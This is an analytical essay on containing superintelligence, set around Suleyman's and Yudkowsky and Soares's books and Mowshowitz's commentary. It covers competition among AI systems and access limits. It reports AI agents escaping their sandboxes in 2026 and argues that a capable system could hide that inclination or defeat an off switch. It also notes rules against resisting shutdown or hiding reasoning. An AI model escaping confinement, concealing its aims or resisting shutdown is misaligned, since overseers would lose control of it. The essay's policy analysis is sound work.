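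The argument from persuasion was also getting weaker when the book came out. Wiblin suggested that a year of rapid progress had made superintelligence sound less crazy, and Suleyman agreed. He was relieved that people could now try a chatbot and imagine one ten or a hundred times better. That same week, Mowshowitz contrasted him with Eric Schmidt, who had told CNN that superintelligence and recursive self-improvement were coming soon and needed careful handling. If a former head of Google could say this on television, the subject could be raised with a general audience. In Suleyman's defence, he worked out much of his argument during the pandemic, before ChatGPT changed what the public was ready to hear.

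Suleyman calls for a large programme of technical safety research, but he keeps quiet about extinction and so gives readers little of the strongest argument for that research. His silence may win readers, but those who worry only about terrorists have little reason to care whether a powerful model would obey anyone.

### A popular book about extinction

Two years later, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tried the opposite approach in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the first organisations to warn about superintelligence. They claim that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, every human being will die.

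Mowshowitz reviewed the book and agreed with the claim, except that he would put "probably" before "dies". He thought it was the best long explanation of the danger. He particularly liked its simple language and well-chosen examples, and he valued its hopeful message that people can still choose not to build such a system. Two years earlier he might have called much the same qualities "normie-friendly", so he evidently had no objection to writing for ordinary readers. He wanted someone to tell them about extinction in terms they could follow. He admitted that he was outside the book's intended audience and found it hard to judge how its readers would react.

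Mowshowitz's recommendation did not extend to the worldwide ban on developing more advanced AI that Yudkowsky and Soares call for. He was not convinced that a ban was the only way, but he thought governments should start building the ability to agree on and enforce a treaty in case they need one.

*More Was Possible*, Asterisk's critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, names Mowshowitz and the blogger Scott Alexander among those who recommend the book to general audiences despite being much less certain of its main premise. The reviewer understands the temptation to welcome anything that draws attention to AI risk, but insists that details matter. Both this book and Suleyman's have trouble meeting that standard. Suleyman left out a danger he took seriously, partly to keep his readers, and Yudkowsky and Soares wrote with more certainty than even a sympathetic critic like Mowshowitz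 shares.

McCluskey gave *The Coming Wave* four stars, mainly because it was a serious attempt by a reputable authority to convince laymen that big changes were imminent. In his *Book review* (2025) of Yudkowsky and Soares, he called them overconfident in dismissing certain safety strategies, but he described the first part of their book as "essential reading" for anyone who was not at least mildly worried about AI.

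## Whether containment can work against superintelligence

Leaving extinction out of *The Coming Wave* matters less if the book's plan would prevent it anyway. Suleyman aimed his ten steps mainly at misuse and at threats to states, but strong enough versions of them might also contain a superintelligence. Mowshowitz gave several reasons to doubt this in "AI #28". They concern AI in general and come mostly from his reply to the economist Tyler Cowen in the same post, and he did not present them as comments on the book. In that reply he wrote that any superintelligence people could build at the time would be "impossible in practice to contain".

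### Limiting access or monitoring use

Mowshowitz shares Suleyman's dislike of mass surveillance. He wrote that if a technology is dangerous enough, the authorities can either limit who gets it or police how people use it. Both take some surveillance and enforcement. He strongly predicted that limiting access to AGI would restrict freedom less than policing its use. This is plausible as long as only a few organisations can train the most capable models, because inspectors can then watch a few large data centres instead of everyone with a computer.

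If he is right, limits on access offer a way out of Suleyman's dilemma between catastrophe and universal surveillance. But Mowshowitz reminded his readers that the choice presupposes that alignment has been solved.

### Three problems

Cowen warned against treating less intelligence as the safer option. Mowshowitz agreed that people should want more human intelligence. He expected smarter humans to preserve what he cares about, but he expected AGI to destroy it.

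Mowshowitz was optimistic about social disruption such as lost jobs, deepfakes and misinformation, which make up a good part of what Suleyman fears for the state. He was pessimistic about alignment and thought nobody should build superintelligent systems before solving it, and he knew of no solution to competition among many superintelligences. He complained that almost nobody was seriously trying to model a world with such competition, and that novelists and screenwriters mostly avoid the difficulty. He gave the example of *Star Trek*, where the ship's computer can create a superintelligence on request and everyone ignores this.

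Mowshowitz wanted an answer to the competition problem before anyone built a second superintelligence, and ideally before the first. He wrote that if there were solutions to both alignment and competition, he would go ahead with superintelligence even at a real risk that everyone dies.

### How people could lose control of obedient systems

Suppose engineers have solved alignment, so that every system does what its owner wants, and that many people own one. A company can have a manager approve each decision its system recommends, or let the system act alone. Since the system is faster and has better judgement, the manager only adds delay and mistakes. A rival that drops the approval step will win the company's customers, so the company eventually drops it too. Governments and armies face the same choice.

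Competition undermines other kinds of restraint in the same way. An owner who tells a system to avoid harming outsiders is at a disadvantage against a less scrupulous rival. An owner also gains by letting the system acquire resources, copy itself and modify the copies to do these things better. Mowshowitz expects some people to set systems free for ideological reasons even when doing so isn't to their advantage.

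Unrestrained AI systems could overtake the rest with only a small advantage in growth, if it lasts. Suppose, for illustration, that they start with 1 per cent of all AI-controlled resources and double them every year, while the rest grow by 50 per cent a year. Unrestrained systems would control the larger share after about 16 years. By then, even if no system had disobeyed anyone, people might still own a great deal on paper, but they would make few of the decisions and would compete for land and energy with systems that use both more productively.

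Suleyman uses nearly the same argument against halting invention unilaterally. Mowshowitz extends it to what owners do with the technology afterwards. One objection is that governments already stop companies from competing by poisoning rivers, and could likewise require human approval for important decisions. Mowshowitz expects this to be much harder than getting today's AI companies to slow down, and he asks people who think a slowdown is impossible why they expect better cooperation later. That question is harder to answer for people who want to race ahead and set the rules afterwards than for Suleyman, who wants the rules first.

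### A pathogen and a superintelligence

The lock on a DNA synthesiser may be a poor model for containing a superintelligence, even though Suleyman treats AI and synthetic biology as parts of one wave. A pathogen adapts only by mutation and selection, so it cannot find out what epidemiologists are planning. A superintelligence could study its barriers and the people who maintain them, then target the weakest point.

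A pathogen needs a new host each time it copies itself, so quarantine can slow it, but a program can run on any suitable computer it reaches, and each copy starts with everything the original had learned. Mowshowitz made a similar point with *Star Trek*'s "augments", genetically enhanced humans who start a war and lose it. He believes they would realistically have won, even though they could not copy themselves or speed up their own thinking.

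Defenders usually get a second chance after an epidemic, with a vaccine and tighter rules for laboratories, but they might not get one after losing control of a superintelligence. Suleyman's demand for "watertight answers" fits superintelligence better than the kind of threat he mostly wrote about.

Biology is a harder case than cybersecurity in one respect. Mowshowitz told The Cognitive Revolution in August 2026 that cyberattacks tend to give gradual warning, because attackers hit poorly defended targets first, whereas a pathogen either can sustain a pandemic or can't. He put the chance of a serious biological incident in the next twelve months at roughly 5 per cent. AI has given some early warnings. In 2026 companies disclosed that AI agents had escaped the environments meant to confine them. Mowshowitz was more concerned that the agents had tried to escape than with how far they got. A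 much more capable system with the same inclination would have good reason to hide it until it could succeed.

### Which of Suleyman's steps carry over

Choke points are the containment measure best suited to superintelligence, because a limit on chips doesn't depend on any model behaving well. In the 2026 interview Mowshowitz favoured similarly blunt limits on computing power. He argued that training is easy to identify, while a law that lists forbidden techniques would soon be out of date. Government licences are also suitable if they cover training as well as sale. Alliances become more important, since a single uncontrolled system anywhere could cause a catastrophe. As an easy first step, he suggested exempting AI companies from antitrust law so that they could test one another's models and make safety agreements, and then extending the same cooperation to China.

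Audits would only partly work against a superintelligence. Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, relied on the principle that checking work is easier than producing it. Mowshowitz replied in "AI #28" that this is false for AI in general, because the checker has to be nearly flawless and the system under test does not. By 2026 he was fairly hopeful about audits of released models, since users would expose a false report on a model's honesty within about two days. But users can provide this check only if the model behaves the same way before and after release, and if people survive its first serious failure and can report it.

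An off switch fails if the system can anticipate its use and prevent it. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, whose paper Mowshowitz discussed in "AI #28", wanted to rely only on systems with a mathematical proof of safety. Mowshowitz thought the work was worth doing but could not see how it would be enough. A proof that nobody can enter a computer without a password does not cover an attacker who tampers with the hardware or threatens the person who knows the password.

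Suleyman's proposals for businesses are the weakest. Mowshowitz argues that restrained owners lose, and a company that combines profit with a social purpose is a restrained owner. Culture and popular movements can still help, but mainly by getting governments to act.

### Objections and the available answers

One reader of "AI #28" on LessWrong agreed that limiting access would be better than monitoring use, but expected the limits to last "a few years perhaps". He argued that once people know powerful AI is possible, clever groups will work out how to build it, as engineers have often done with a rival's invention. Better algorithms could make up for missing chips, and there are many small private data centres. If a basement bitcoin miner's equipment is enough to build powerful AI, monitoring use is the only option left, and that is the surveillance Suleyman and Mowshowitz both want to avoid.

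This objection is strong against access limits as a permanent solution but weaker against them as a way to gain time, which is all Suleyman asks of choke points. In 2026 Mowshowitz himself said it was "really, really hard" to stop others from following close behind a released model.

In *The Three Filters*, Amadori concludes that international agreement must come first. States would need to know at all times that nobody is developing superintelligence, and know that the other states know this too. A commenter replied that one laboratory or country might gain a decisive lead before its rivals understood what was happening. If it had also solved alignment, it could escape the competition and would then have power over everyone else. Mowshowitz had already written that people who secretly hope for this should admit it and accept what follows.

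A second reader of "AI #28" asked why a friendly superintelligence would not bargain for humanity. He imagined a system that pursues what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. It could negotiate with other superintelligences to keep humans safe and get them a galaxy or two. Such a system would do more than obey, whereas Mowshowitz's argument is about systems that serve their separate owners, none of which has to represent humanity.

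A friendly system would also need something to bargain with. In the comments on *How do we solve the alignment problem*, one reader argues that a system with long-term goals can copy whatever strategy its ruthless rivals use, growing as fast as they do and spending its wealth on humans later. That answers part of the competition argument, because a system that can put off helping humans need not grow more slowly. But people need food and clean air all along, so the system would have to spend some of its wealth on them early.

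*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* takes a middle position, that humanity could survive with a handful of superintelligences controlled by a few governments, but not indefinitely. So bargaining looks most promising when there are few parties. Keeping the number small requires limits on access, which the first reader expects to fail within years.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

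In April 2026, Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. It restricted access because of a leap in the model's hacking ability, it said. Epoch AI, in "Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?" (June 2026), found that the model had made a real jump in exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but that its practical gain in finding them was unclear. On 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use. According to its announcement, "Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5" (June 2026), safeguards would send some requests to a weaker model. In Mowshowitz's terms, Anthropic had gone from limiting access to policing use in about two months.

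The two-month restriction gave defenders a head start, which is what Suleyman wants from a choke point. But Anthropic chose both to impose it and to lift it, so this didn't show whether a law could have kept it in place longer. The restriction was also meant to stop human hackers rather than a superintelligence.

Mowshowitz told The Cognitive Revolution that delays of this kind may not slow the most advanced work, because a company's researchers keep using the model that the public can't have. The gap between what insiders and outsiders know then grows. Keeping a model inside the company guards well against misuse, but such a model may be the most worrying kind if the danger is loss of control, since it can help build its successor out of public view.

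### Suleyman turns to controlling the model

In 2023 Suleyman thought talk of superintelligence put policymakers off, but two years later he was leading a new Microsoft team to build it. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) asks how anyone can contain a system designed to keep getting smarter than people. He defines "contain" as "secure and control", which shifts the emphasis from society's control of a technology to people's control of a particular system. Because the system would keep improving, people would have to contain and align it "constantly, in perpetuity", and every company and government would have to take part. He wrote that nobody he had met had a reassuring answer. This is much closer to Mowshowitz's position than anything Suleyman said to 80,000 Hours.

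Suleyman proposes building systems for particular fields, with limits on their autonomy. His example is a Microsoft diagnostic system that solved up to 85 per cent of a medical journal's hardest cases, while doctors solved about 20 per cent at best. A narrow tool can evidently be very valuable. But he also concedes that less safe kinds of superintelligence might develop faster and operate more freely, which again raises the problem of competition. Albergotti (2025) reports in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* that Microsoft will put human control ahead of maximum capability, but this commitment does not bind its rivals.

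In December 2025 Suleyman promised to stop work on any system that might "run away from us", according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025). The promise is useful only if Microsoft can recognise such a system in time.

The September 2026 draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* forbids models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). A model must also fail at a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, September 2026, "Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control"). The draft is 37 pages long and is to guide development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*).

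Such a rule restrains a model only if training has made the model follow it, so the code is largely an attempt at alignment, the problem that made Mowshowitz pessimistic. The code also binds only Microsoft's models. Suleyman has called on the leading laboratories to coordinate on safety and to tell third parties how capable their models are, in a Fortune interview described in *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026).

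*A warning about ‘model welfare’* (Suleyman, 2026), published two days after the draft appeared, criticised Anthropic for training its models to believe that they might be conscious. Suleyman is certain that they are not, and he argued that a system which thinks it has rights may be impossible to control. One LessWrong reader of *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* had the opposite concern and was uncomfortable with building "machine slaves". Whether or not models are conscious, Suleyman's warning implies that a model's training can make it impossible to contain, so he can no longer treat alignment as the easier half of the job.

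### One superintelligence or many

Mowshowitz still had no solution to competition in August 2026, but he described the alternatives more fully and said, "All of them sound terrifying." With a single dominant AI, he told The Cognitive Revolution, many problems become easier. Nobody has to worry about a more ruthless rival, the same limits can apply to everyone, and people can reserve parts of life for human decisions. But some small group, or the AI itself, decides for everybody. With many AIs, power is less concentrated, but nobody controls the overall direction, and competition pushes people aside.

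Mowshowitz thought that people tend to pick the danger they don't understand to avoid the one they do. Those who fear concentrated power choose many AIs and hope that superintelligence never becomes real. This applies fairly well to the Suleyman of 2023, who understood authoritarian governments and terrorists and called self-improving AI a distraction, but less well to his 2025 essay.

Mowshowitz also corrected a common error in calculating the chance of catastrophe from AI. David Dalrymple, a researcher in the British government's Safeguarded AI programme, had reportedly lowered his estimate of that chance from about 70 per cent to under 5 because he had become hopeful about alignment. Mowshowitz replied that a 95 per cent chance of alignment still leaves at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, assuming that failure is fatal. If competition then ruined one in five of the worlds where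 alignment worked, to take an invented figure, the total would be 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2, or 24 per cent.

Mowshowitz (2026) was no more optimistic by October. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he wrote that Anthropic could probably manage if safety mainly required care and competent operations, but that things looked "rather grim for everyone" if the problems went well beyond that.

In August he advised slowing down if AI were about to automate most AI research, with each model training the next in a month and then in a week. The limits would apply to training and perhaps to the computing power that companies spend on unreleased models, which would close the gap left by the Mythos restriction. He thought little would be lost. He argued that anyone in 2020 would have immediately agreed to use models three months behind the best in exchange for much lower risk, unless they expected progress so explosive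 that three months mattered enormously. Anyone who expects such progress, he argued, has a strong reason to slow down.
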